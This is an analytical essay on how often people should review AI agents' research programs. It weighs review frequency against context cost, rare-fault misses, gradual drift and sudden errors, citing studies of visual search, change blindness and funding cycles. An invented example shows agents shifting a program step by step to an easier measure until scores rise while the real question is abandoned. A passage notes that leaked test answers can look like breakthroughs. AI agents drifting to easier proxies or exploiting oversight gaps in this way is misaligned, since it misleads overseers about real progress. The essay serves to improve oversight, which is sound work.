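If α is 0.9 and finding out takes a day on average (h = 1 per day), the superior approves any project with a useful life of nine days or less without reading it. A direction decision also has a short useful life when the next review can reverse it a few days later.

AI agents can usually keep working while someone reviews their plan, so the comparison isn't exact. The review then mainly takes up the reviewer's own time, which has to be calculated differently.

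### How a shorter interval reduces the value of looking

Consider one of the six programs from the earlier example, with a context cost a of 1.5 hours. Assume that bad directions arise at random at a rate λ of 0.04 a week, or about two a year, and that the organization would give up ℓ = 50 hours of reviewing time to avoid each week of misdirected work.

A reviewer who examined the program last time now has to decide whether to look again or leave it until the next review. On average, λT bad directions have arisen since the last look. If the reviewer waits, each one continues for another T weeks and costs ℓT. The expected loss from waiting, which is also the value of looking now, is

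λT × ℓT = λℓT²

Waiting until the next review means the reviewer has to catch up on the context one fewer time, but examining the new work will still take just as long.

| Review interval | Bad directions since the last look | Cost of leaving one until the next review | Value of looking now | Context cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.16 | 200 hours | 32 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 2 weeks | 0.08 | 100 hours | 8 hours | 1.5 hours |
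| 1 week | 0.04 | 50 hours | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Half a week | 0.02 | 25 hours | 0.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

Halving the time between reviews cuts the value of looking to a quarter, because the reviewer is half as likely to find something and loses half as much by waiting until the next review. Looking is worth more than five times the effort of getting the context when reviews are two weeks apart, but only a third of that effort when there are two reviews a week. The value and the effort are equal when reviews are about six days apart.

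A reviewer who saw the program three days ago may need less than 1.5 hours to refamiliarize themselves with it. But even 45 minutes would be more than the half hour of their time that looking is worth.

The calculation assumes that the damage builds up steadily and that stopping the program stops it. These assumptions don't hold for a program that could do something irreversible within a day or two, such as releasing a dangerous model, because even frequent reviews would come too late. A higher ℓ covers some less extreme cases, such as a program whose results other teams quickly build on.

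### The interval a reviewer would choose

Suppose that the reviewer could choose the interval. Looking every T weeks costs a/T hours a week in context. A bad direction arises at a random point between two looks, so it continues for half an interval on average, and the expected loss is λℓT/2 a week. The total of the two is

a/T + λℓT/2

This is lowest when both parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2a / λℓ)

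For this program, T is √(3/2), or about 1.2 weeks. Businesses use a formula of the same form to decide how often to reorder stock, with a fixed cost per order in place of the context cost.

On a half-weekly schedule, the reviewer can get close to that interval by looking properly at only some of the reviews:

| Reviews with a real look | Context, hours a week | Expected loss, hours a week | Total |
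|---|---|---|---|
| Every one | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Every second | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Every third | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Every fourth | 0.75 | 2 | 2.75 |

Looking at every second review is as good as looking at every third, and both are better than looking every time. The reviewer would skip some reviews even with only one program to review and the whole week free, though lack of time makes skipping more likely.

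Because of the square root, bad guesses change the result fairly little. If bad directions were four times as common, the chosen interval would only halve. The interval also lengthens when the reviewer doesn't bear the full loss from a mistake. Someone who spends their own afternoon on context but bears only a quarter of the organization's loss would look every 2.4 weeks instead of every 1.2, without being careless or dishonest.

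The rule also assumes that a real look always finds a bad direction. If each look found 70% of bad directions, independently of earlier looks, the best interval would be about 0.9 weeks, because some would need a second look. The extra looks don't help if the reviewer keeps missing the same problem for the same reason.

If a program runs twice as fast, bad directions probably arise twice as often and each week of misdirected work wastes twice as much, so the best interval between full reviews halves to 0.6 weeks. But at that speed, the reviewer with six programs and 12 hours a week can't fully examine each one more often than every week and a half. Skipping reviews is then no longer a sensible choice, because the reviewer would want to look more often than they can.

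### When skipping becomes dangerous

Skipping a review is harmless if everyone knows about it. The reviewer could record that they last examined the program on Monday and that Thursday's approval only lets it run until they next examine it. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a superior who rubber-stamps decisions from one who deliberately leaves minor matters to subordinates and steps in on important ones. A reviewer who openly skips every second review is delegating in a similar way.

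Approving without looking becomes dangerous when other people assume that every approval followed an examination. Reviewing twice a week produces 104 approvals a year, but only 35 to 52 of them would follow a real examination. Another team might build on a program's results because the program passed a review the day before, even though nobody had examined it for ten days.

The problem may not show in the results for some time. In the model of peer review by You and colleagues, reviewers properly check some papers and judge the rest by signs that are easier to see. If they check half, and the errors in their quick judgements vary as much as the papers' true quality, the scores still have a correlation of 0.89 with quality. But authors gain more from making a paper look good when fewer papers get a real check, and in the model they can stop putting effort into being right while the scores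 still seem reliable.

"The next review will catch it" is also a good reason to skip looking only if the reviewer remembers how long it has been since the last real look. On the half-weekly schedule, looking is worth 0.5 hours at the first review after a real look. If the reviewer keeps skipping, it is worth 1 hour at the second review and 1.5 at the third, which equals the context time. A reviewer who always assumes that the last review was a real one values looking at 0.5 hours every time and never looks. If a program stays on its first bad direction until someone looks, a year of never looking loses about 1,500 reviewer-hours on average. Looking during every second or third review loses about 130, including the context time.

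Few reviewers would knowingly skip a year, but they might count a skim as a review. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Participants readily identified the faulty work when a defect in the agent's code caused a visible failure, but when a defect produced no error message, they often missed it and still felt highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others had misread evidence of the defect. A research direction rarely produces an error message, so a reviewer who spends ten minutes with the charts could sincerely believe they have examined the program.

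Sharing responsibility can also lead reviewers to approve without looking, since each may expect another to look. Aghion and Tirole found that when several superiors share a project's profits equally, each has less reason to examine it, so the subordinate often ends up with more real authority. Adding enough superiors can outweigh this effect if examination quickly becomes harder for any one person.

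### Rare problems are easier to miss

Even a reviewer who looks every time may catch fewer bad directions when they are rare, and frequent reviews make them rarer. With λ = 0.04, about 15% of reviews held every four weeks would come after a new bad direction had arisen, compared with 2% of half-weekly ones. (Skipping offsets some of this. Someone who looks at every third half-weekly review would find a new bad direction in about 6% of their looks.)

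In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects and were surprisingly bad at finding them when few of the pictures contained one. Other researchers have since found the same in many kinds of search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates can rise from 10% to 30–40% when targets become rarer and nothing else changes.

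Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, and their criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity didn't reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the larger studies found smaller shifts, which may mean that small studies with weak results went unpublished.

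A stricter criterion can be rational. In the signal detection model, suppose that a reviewer's sensitivity d′ is 1.5 and that they consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. With a share p of bad directions, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

c = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p) / 9p] / d′

When 10% of directions are bad, the best threshold, c, is 0.75 and the reviewer catches 77% of the bad ones. When 2% are bad, c rises to 1.88 and the reviewer catches 35%, although they can tell good directions from bad just as well as before. The best threshold would be even higher if frequent reviews also made each miss less harmful.

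This reasoning can fail in the same way as skipping. Missing a faulty direction does little harm only if a later review catches it, and a reviewer who keeps using the higher threshold may approve the same fault several times.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening, where cancer is rare, over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test session, where half the cases had cancer. According to a news summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. The session differed from clinical work in other ways, such as having no patient waiting for the result. Rarity is still a likely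 cause, because the same pattern appears in laboratory experiments that change only the prevalence.

Even when problems are common, a particular kind of problem can be rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Someone who reviews research programs may often see overambitious plans but almost never see correct answers leak into the training data, so they could get good at spotting overambitious plans and still miss a leak.

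All of these are visual searches, and some of the misses may come from people getting used to pressing the "nothing there" key. That habit is unlikely to explain much in a two-hour review, but the effect of expectations on the criterion seems more likely to carry over.

### When rarity makes people object more

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals, which other people had already rated as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching instead.

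Levari and colleagues asked students to approve or reject proposals. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third. For the other half, it was a third for the first 96 proposals and then fell in steps to about 4%. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, the second group began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have approved earlier. The first group's judgments didn't change. Levari and colleagues call this widening of the students' idea of "unethical" prevalence-induced concept change.

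They found the same effect when people judged whether faces looked threatening and whether dots were blue. In the dot experiments, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, and paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer dots blue.

Feedback seems to explain much of the difference between these results and those of Wolfe and colleagues. People who are told after every decision whether they were right will mostly hear that there was nothing to find, so they come to expect nothing and want stronger evidence before reporting a problem. Without feedback, people have only their own answers to go by. After a long run of saying "no", they may begin to suspect that they are overlooking something and report a problem on weaker evidence.

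Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each decision made the shift towards stricter criteria about one standard deviation larger (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9). In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, volunteers who received feedback became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare. Without feedback, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed. According to Caruso and colleagues, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* found that both novices and experts became stricter with feedback, and that neither group shifted significantly without it. So the shift towards stricter criteria often disappears without feedback, but people become more ready to object mainly in tasks like those of Levari and colleagues, where they sort items along a scale.

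Immediate feedback is impossible in most real reviews. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity documents, points out that nobody would need a person to decide if the right answer were already known. A direction reviewer may wait months to learn whether an approval was right. The experiments without feedback therefore seem the closer match, which suggests that reviewers could keep objecting, and even object to smaller faults, as the agents' plans improve.

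But a reviewer may treat the absence of bad news as feedback. If they approve a plan and the program's score keeps rising, the approval looks right even when the direction is wrong. Objecting in a real organization also leads to arguments and delays, while the students could reject a proposal by pressing a key. The students had only about 25 words to read, with nothing hidden in them. A fault in a research direction may be hidden in the logs, so finding it is more like searching a cluttered picture.

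A reviewer could plausibly show both effects at once. They might object more often to faults that are easy to see, such as a vague milestone or a missing error bar, while becoming less likely to find a rare fault that takes an hour to uncover. Their rate of objections could then stay the same for a year while they caught fewer of the bad directions.

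## Can reviewers notice a change of direction when reviews come close together?

A reviewer who pays full attention at every review and objects readily can still miss a program that goes wrong gradually. When reviews come closer together, each report covers less work, so it contains less evidence of where the program is heading.

### Steady drift and random variation

Suppose a program is drifting away from its goal by an average of δ a week. Its plans also change for harmless reasons, such as a failed experiment, and these changes move it a little closer to the goal or further from it at random. Their typical size in one week (the standard deviation) is σ. Over an interval of T weeks, the drift adds up to δT. The harmless changes partly cancel out, so together they grow only to σ√T. If the reviewer compares each report with the last one, their sensitivity is the drift divided by the random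 variation:

d′ = δT / (σ√T) = (δ/σ)√T

If a week's drift is as large as a week's random variation, d′ is 2 for reviews every four weeks, 1 for weekly reviews and about 0.45 for daily reviews in a five-day week. The third and fourth columns of the table assume a neutral criterion, meaning a threshold halfway between the averages for sound and drifting programs.

| Reviews | d′ | Drift caught in one review | False alarms in one review of a sound program | Drift caught within four weeks, with false alarms held equal |
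|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every four weeks | 2 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Weekly | 1 | 69% | 31% | 66% |
| Daily | 0.45 | 59% | 41% | 42% |

Weekly reviews give the reviewer four chances to catch the drift. With a neutral criterion, the reviewer would almost certainly object at least once in four weeks, but would also object at least once to 77% of sound programs. The last column therefore shows results with the threshold raised until a sound program has the same 16% chance of drawing an objection in four weeks on every schedule. With this adjustment, the extra chances don't make up for the weaker evidence in each report.

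Reviewers regain a d′ of 2 if they lay four weekly reports, or 20 daily ones, side by side and judge the whole change. They lose sensitivity when they compare each report only with the one before it. With weekly reports, d′ then stays at 1 for as long as the drift continues. If they instead compare each weekly report with the goal that people originally approved, d′ is 1 after one week, 1.4 after two, 2 after four and 4 after sixteen.

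Short intervals make drift even harder to notice if the random variation comes from the measurements. A benchmark score may move by two points when agents rerun the same test, and that error is as large in a daily report as in a monthly one. In that case d′ falls in proportion to T rather than to its square root. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 for monthly reports would have 0.5 for weekly reports and 0.1 for daily ones, and would catch the drift in 52% of daily reviews, compared with 50% by guessing.

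Nobody can measure δ or σ from a real research plan, so the percentages are only illustrations. The pattern holds whenever drift keeps going in one direction while harmless changes vary in direction.

### A program that drifts to an easier measure

In an invented example, people approve a program to find a training method that makes AI models admit their own mistakes at the end of long software projects. The agents running the program then propose one change a week.

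| Review | Proposed change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Test on one-hour tasks instead of projects that take days | The agents can run many more tests |
| Week 2 | Plant an error in each task instead of waiting for the model to make one | The agents know the right answer in every test |
| Week 3 | Let an AI grader, instead of an expert, check whether the model reports the error | The grader agrees with experts on 95% of a sample |
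| Week 4 | Have the model fill in an error form instead of writing freely | The grader makes fewer mistakes |

Over the month, the score rises from 40% to 90%. At every review, the reviewer sees one small change, a good reason for it, and better results than last time. But by the fourth week, the program measures whether a model can find a planted error in an hour-long task and enter it in a form that asks for errors. People had wanted to know whether a model would volunteer its own mistakes after days of work, and the program no longer collects evidence about that.

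The only difference between the third and fourth reports is a new form, but a reviewer who compares the fourth with the original goal can clearly see that everything difficult about the question is gone. The reviewer could then ask the agents to try their best method on ten full-length projects before refining it further. An objection in the first week would probably have been a false alarm, because researchers often simplify a problem and return to the hard version later.

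Approving each step makes the drift harder to see, because the plan that the reviewer approved in week 2 tends to become the standard for week 3. To avoid this, the reviewer has to treat approving a step as separate from changing the goal, and keep the old goal as the standard until they deliberately replace it.

Reviewers should judge the direction of research against its goal rather than its original plan, because good research often departs from its plan. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how the geneticist Mario Capecchi proposed three projects in 1980 to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research. The reviewers liked two of them and urged Capecchi to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi took the money and put almost all the effort into the third project,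 so anyone checking the laboratory against the plan the NIH preferred would have found it badly off course. Within four years the project was working, and the next reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." It later won Capecchi a share of a Nobel prize.

### Do people overlook gradual change?

No study seems to have directly tested whether reviewers miss gradual drift in a research program. The clearest evidence that people overlook change in small steps comes from experiments on vision. In *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) rotated a picture of a scene one degree at a time. Participants often thought the scene had not changed even when the view differed considerably from the original. But people who had missed the rotation reliably noticed when the picture jumped back to the original view in a single step.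 Their memory of the scene had shifted with the rotation without their realizing it, so the original view looked like a change.

Someone who follows a program week by week might come to see its current direction as normal, and notice how far it has moved only when they reread the original goal.

Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, showed 198 people a cartoon couch that slowly changed color. Afterwards, 78% said they hadn't noticed a change. When participants picked the couch's current color from a color wheel, they tended to choose one from earlier in the sequence. The more the color had changed, the further behind their choices fell. In a laboratory version, 12 people did the task repeatedly, so they knew the color could change, but their choices were still biased towards the past. This suggests that warning reviewers about drift may not be enough.

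What people remember during a slow change helps explain why they miss it. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) used 20-second videos in which a large area changed color over 16 seconds. People who missed the change had a precise but fragile memory of the most recent moments, and a longer-lasting memory that was too vague to distinguish one stage of the change from another. Comparing the two memories probably wouldn't have revealed the change. A reviewer who remembers only that a program is "about models admitting mistakes" has the same difficulty, because that description fits the invented program as well in week 4 as it did at the start.

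These changes take seconds, and judging a color is very different from judging a plan. A reviewer can also reread earlier documents, which the people watching the couch couldn't do. But a reviewer who is short of time is likely to open only the latest report.

Research on how people judge gradual misconduct would be closer to direction review, but the best-known study has not held up. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported that people accept others' unethical behavior more readily when it gets worse gradually than when it changes abruptly. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in Francesca Gino's joint papers came from, that a direct replication of one representative study had not confirmed the original result. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four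 of the paper's studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data for any of them. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after an investigation into alleged research misconduct (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). She had fought the allegations for years (The Harvard Crimson, *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*).

Other studies give the idea little support. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose, Suh and colleagues (2020) asked auditors to evaluate decisions by financial executives, and the auditors did not react to whether a minor violation had come first. In the four experiments of *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came abruptly than when they had already committed minor corruption. But the bribery experiments concern people's own conduct,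 and neither study tests a long series of small steps that someone else has to approve. The argument for checking programs against their original goals therefore depends mainly on the arithmetic of drift, with some support from research on vision.

### Reacting to the latest results

Someone who sees every small change in a program may also react to meaningless ones. Lurie and Swaminathan (2009), in *Is timely information always better?*, ran four experiments in which people managed inventory. When demand contained random noise, people who received feedback more often performed worse, even though they could respond sooner to changes in demand. They focused too much on the latest data and didn't compare enough across periods, much like a reviewer who compares each report only with the previous one.

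Few managers would expect this. In a Georgia Tech release, Lurie suggested that many retailers would choose a daily recap of tomato soup sales over a weekly or monthly one, thinking it would give them an edge.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data* reports that the participants were undergraduates, and an experienced research lead may have a better sense of how much a score moves by chance. But overreacting could do more damage in research than in a shop, because a lead who redirects the agents after every bad day might prevent a sound program from finishing anything. In the drift model, a reviewer with a neutral criterion would challenge a sound program in 41% of daily reviews, or about twice a week.

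Experienced workers don't always benefit from more frequent feedback either. In a field experiment, Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez (2016) gave 800 professionals working for an insurance repair company weekly or monthly feedback on their performance, with more or less detail. Those who got detailed monthly feedback did best. Weekly feedback, whether detailed or not, led to no better performance than the control group's summary monthly feedback. The result is only a loose guide to reviewing research, because these professionals were learning about their own work rather than deciding the direction of someone else's. But it suggests that a detailed monthly report can be more useful than an equally detailed weekly one.

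Frequent evaluation can also make people too cautious. Gneezy and Potters (1997), in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, found that people took less risk when they evaluated their returns more often. "Myopic loss aversion" predicts this, because people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and those who look often see more losses.

A bet with a 67% chance of losing $1 and a 33% chance of winning $2.50 makes money on average. Over three rounds, the chance of an overall loss falls to 30%. Someone who gives losses one and a half times as much weight as gains would refuse a single round but accept three together.

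*The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk Taking* describes a retest of this effect with much greater statistical power than almost all earlier studies. The retest changed the original design in several ways, including smaller returns and longer investment periods, and the effect appeared in every version. This is evidence against some researchers' argument that the effect appears only in highly artificial settings.

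Exploratory research resembles the bet, because most attempts fail and a few successes make up for the rest. Someone who reviews a research program daily will mostly see failures, and may steer it towards something safer or stop it. Frequent reviews could therefore lead some reviewers to approve bad programs out of habit and others to give up on good ones too early. The strength of the second tendency is uncertain, because a research lead isn't betting their own money and may expect most experiments to fail.

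### Scientists on longer funding cycles

The evidence closest to direction review comes from a comparison of two ways to fund biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American non-profit, appoints scientists for about five years and typically renews them at least once. A typical grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lasts three years, and the reviewers who consider renewing it are less forgiving of failure. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who depended on other funders, especially the NIH. They dropped scientists with no good match in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of the HHMI scientists.

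They estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the most cited 1% by about 96%. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. If HHMI had picked the best scientists and left their work unchanged, one wouldn't expect more failures as well as more successes. The scientists' topics changed too, with about 10% less overlap between the keywords of their earlier and later papers than in the comparison group.

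These gains took four to five years to appear. For the first three years after appointment, the two groups' output was about the same, and the HHMI scientists may have briefly produced fewer highly cited papers. Anyone who judged the HHMI program at the end of a typical NIH grant would have seen no benefit.

The interval between reviews was only one of the differences between the two programs. HHMI scientists also had larger research budgets and received better feedback. They could drop an unpromising project quickly, because HHMI funded people while the NIH funded specific projects. Per dollar, they didn't publish more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The HHMI judges may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Azoulay and colleagues think the program's incentives are the most likely explanation, but their comparison can't show how much of the gain came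 from longer intervals alone.

During their five-year terms, HHMI scientists attended annual meetings where they got criticism and ideas from one another, without having to win renewal each year. The first renewal was also lenient. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the remaining ones after the second, and a scientist's achievements significantly affected only the second decision. For renewal, scientists submitted a short proposal and their five most notable papers from the whole term, out of an average of 29, so a panel could judge several years of work together. The comparison is therefore better evidence against frequent decisions that can end a line of work than against looking at it often.

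Part of the benefit may not carry over to AI research. Scientists avoid risky projects partly because losing a grant could close their laboratory, and AI agents don't have careers to protect. But exploratory work takes time to show results whoever does it, so a reviewer can still stop it too soon. In a program that runs ten times as fast, the equivalent of HHMI's five-year term would be six months.

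### Sudden errors

Some changes of direction are sudden. Agents might switch to a dataset that contains the test answers, or abandon the main experiment after one failed run. Suppose such a change takes a program as far from its goal as four weeks of drift would, or 4σ. A longer interval between reviews adds random variation to the report but doesn't make the change any larger, so d′ = 4/√T.

| Reviews | d′ for steady drift | d′ for a sudden error equal to four weeks of drift | Average time until the next review |
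|---|---|---|---|
| Every four weeks | 2 | 2 | 2 weeks |
| Weekly | 1 | 4 | half a week |
| Daily | 0.45 | 8.9 | half a day |

Here a shorter interval lets the reviewer see the error more clearly and stop it sooner. If each week of misdirected work does as much harm as losing 50 hours of reviewing time, as in the earlier example, the average loss before the next review is equivalent to 100 hours with reviews every four weeks and 5 hours with daily reviews.

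The last report is also the better comparison for detecting sudden errors. If a program had run soundly for 16 weeks before the error, random variation since the start would have grown to 4σ, so d′ against the original goal would be only about 1. To catch both drift and sudden errors, a reviewer needs to compare each new report with the last one and with the original goal.

They should also question sudden rises in the score as well as falls, since leaked test answers can look like a breakthrough.

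## Can more frequent review make oversight worse?

In the example of a sudden error, the benefit of daily reviews was calculated on the assumption that the next review would catch the problem. But a reviewer who has 24 minutes for a review that needs 1.6 hours will often miss it, and the program then continues at least until the following review. More frequent reviews come sooner but leave less time for each one, so they can make oversight better or worse.

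### How long a bad direction lasts

Let q be the chance that a review catches a bad direction when there is one. As before, a bad direction lasts half an interval, T/2, on average before the next review. Every miss then adds a full interval, T.

Someone who rolls a die until a six comes up needs six rolls on average, because each roll has a one in six chance. In the same way, a reviewer needs 1/q reviews on average to catch the problem. The last of these is the catch, which leaves 1/q − 1 misses. The average delay is therefore

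T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

The formula treats misses as independent, so it gives a reviewer who overlooked a fault on Monday the same chance of catching it on Thursday.

Suppose a full review catches 80% of bad directions. The average delay is then 0.75 intervals, which is 1.5 weeks with reviews every two weeks and 0.75 weeks with weekly reviews. As long as the reviewer has time for full reviews, holding them twice as often halves the delay.

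For the reviewer with six programs and 12 hours a week, this stops once reviews are more frequent than weekly. If they review each program twice a week, they have 57% of the time each review needs, and if they review each one five times a week, they have 25%. The delay then depends on how much a reviewer can still find in a shortened review. The table gives the average delay in weeks.

| Chance of catching a bad direction | Weekly | Twice a week | Five times a week |
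|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 80%, because the reviewer gets extra hours | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Falls in proportion to the time available | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Falls with the square of the time available | 0.75 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Is zero without enough time to regain context | 0.75 | never caught | never caught |

If a review's chance of catching a bad direction falls in proportion to the time spent on it, each review catches 46% of bad directions on the twice-weekly schedule and 20% on the five-a-week schedule. Over a week, two reviews catch 71% and five catch 67%, while a single full review catches 80%. The extra reviews don't help, but they do little harm because the delay grows by less than one working day.

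The chance of catching a fault could plausibly fall with the square of the review time, because the reviewer might have to notice an odd result and then have time left to follow it up. If the chance of each step falls in proportion to the time, the chance of completing both falls with its square. Each review then catches 26% of bad directions with two reviews a week and 5% with five. If each week of misdirected work counts as a loss of 50 reviewer-hours, as in the earlier examples, moving from weekly reviews to five a week would add a loss equivalent to about 160 reviewer-hours for every bad direction.

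In the last row, the reviewer catches nothing in a one-hour review because learning the context alone takes more than an hour. This is true however many reviews they hold, so the organization would get 12 approvals a week with no oversight.

The lower three rows assume that the reviewer divides the 12 hours evenly. A reviewer on the twice-weekly schedule who fully examines each program at every second review gets back to a delay of 0.75 weeks, whichever row is right. Adding reviews therefore does the most harm when the rules or the reviewer's sense of fairness require equal time for each review.

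The formula also gives the point at which more reviews stop helping. Going from weekly to twice-weekly reviews shortens the delay only if each review still catches more than 50% of bad directions. With five reviews a week, each has to catch more than about 24%. These thresholds are well below 80%, so each review can catch far fewer bad directions before the more frequent schedule lengthens the delay.

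Approval fatigue alone may not be enough to make more frequent review harmful. In the earlier model of attention, a reviewer to whom all reviews feel alike keeps 80% of their attention with weekly reviews and 66% with twice-weekly ones. If the chance of catching a bad direction falls in proportion to attention, and the reviewer has time for full reviews, adding a second review each week still cuts the delay from 1.1 weeks to 0.7. If the reviews are also too short, and the chance falls in proportion to time as well, the delay rises to 1.4 weeks. Fatigue and lack of time together could therefore do harm even where either alone would be tolerable.

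### How much worse is a shorter review?

The answer depends heavily on how steeply quality falls as reviewers spend less time on each review, and the best evidence comes from medical screening. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* cites a study by Elsheikh and colleagues of laboratory technologists who examine slides of cells for signs of disease. When the time per slide fell by 26%, from 5 minutes to 3.7, abnormal findings dropped from 10.4% to 8.3% and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%.

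These figures suggest different rates at which accuracy falls as review speeds up. Abnormal findings fell by a fifth, nearly in proportion to the cut in review time, though some of the lost findings may have been false alarms. If the false-negative rate is the share of abnormal slides that technologists missed, they still caught 93% of those slides, compared with 96% before, which is a small drop given that they had a quarter less time. English mammogram readers were no less accurate after a similar speed-up, but they could slow down for a difficult image, which an overloaded reviewer can't always do.

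In *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, radiographers gave first opinions on images during shifts with very different workloads. The average workload rose by almost half from each shift to the next, but accuracy was not significantly associated with the shift. Radiographers may have had enough time for every image even on the busiest shift, in which case the result is little evidence of how reviewers perform when they have far more work than time. The study was also retrospective, and patients may have differed between shifts.

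Overall, when experts have moderately less time, their detection rate seems to fall by a smaller proportion than the time does, which would favor twice-weekly reviews. For example, if the chance of catching a bad direction were proportional to the square root of the time available, the delay would drop to 0.58 weeks with two reviews a week and 0.40 weeks with five.

These findings may not hold for research directions, for two reasons. First, the busiest schedule cuts review time by 75%, far more than any of these studies did. Second, a reviewer may spend all of a short review learning the context of a research program, whereas a slide or mammogram needs so little background that even a quick look can find something. Patent examination, which also requires a lot of reading before a decision, showed a clearer loss when examiners had half the time.

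### When a reviewer keeps missing the same fault

Assuming that misses are independent makes every schedule look better than it is, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose a full review catches 95% of the easy faults but only 20% of the hard ones, and one fault in five is hard. The reviewer still catches 80% of new faults at the first attempt. With weekly reviews, an easy fault lasts 0.55 weeks on average and a hard one 4.5 weeks. The overall average is 1.3 weeks, compared with the 0.75 that the simple formula gives.

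Shorter intervals help with the hard faults only if each review brings a new chance of finding them. A reviewer who doesn't know which test would reveal a fault is no more likely to run it at the next review than at this one. In the extreme case, the reviewer catches 80% of faults at the first review after they appear and never catches the rest. More frequent reviews then only shorten the wait, which averages half an interval, for faults the reviewer would have caught anyway.

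In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people often missed silent defects. Their confidence was about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot, which suggests that reviewers' confidence gives them little warning of such defects. Dissanayake and colleagues report no test in which people reviewed the same work again, so how often people would miss the same defect twice is still unknown.

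Drift is an exception, because it becomes easier to see against the original goal each week, so the formula overstates how long it lasts.

### When more reviews do help

More frequent reviews help a reviewer with spare time. If a colleague took over three of the six programs, both people would have time for full reviews twice a week, and the average delay would fall from 0.75 weeks to 0.38.

More frequent reviews also help if returning sooner makes the context much easier to recall. If recalling it took 45 minutes, full twice-weekly reviews would just fit into the 12 hours, and the schedule in the last row of the table would halve the delay instead of catching nothing.

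An experiment with AI agents gives some support for this. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. In some trials people checked the work only at the end. In others they also checked it at points a model chose by weighing the time for each check against the time needed to find an error and redo everything after it.

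The extra checks cut the average time for a task from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%. Each check took 38% less time than a check in the other trials, because people only had to consider the most recent steps. They still spent more time checking in total, which is consistent with part of the effort recurring at every check. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late.

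These conditions were unusually good for frequent checking. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, whereas in the earlier example only about 2% of half-weekly direction reviews would come after a new bad direction had arisen. The model also assumes that a check never misses an error and treats everything before an approved step as correct. In Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study of eight people, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Some of these errors were ambiguous, such as a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links. Direction reviews involve many similar judgements. The main experiment measured how quickly people finished, so it can't show whether they caught a larger share of errors.

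Frequent reviews are more valuable when damage grows quickly, provided the reviews are good. Suppose other projects build on a program's results, so that a mistake left for twice as long does four times the harm. Halving the interval between full reviews then cuts the expected damage to a quarter. But for the overloaded reviewer whose chance of catching a mistake falls in proportion to the time spent on each review, going from weekly to twice-weekly reviews would raise the expected damage by 44%, although the average delay grows by only an eighth. This is because weak reviews let more bad directions pass several reviews in a row, and those long delays cause most of the harm.

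The comparison changes if the harm becomes permanent within a day. In a five-day week, a weekly review has a one in five chance of falling within the day after a mistake, so with q = 0.8 it catches 16% of mistakes in time. Daily reviews would catch 80% if the reviewer had time to do them in full, 20% if quality fell in proportion to the time spent, and 5% if it fell with the square of that time. Rather poor daily reviews can therefore be slightly better than good weekly ones here, but most of the damage still happens with either schedule.

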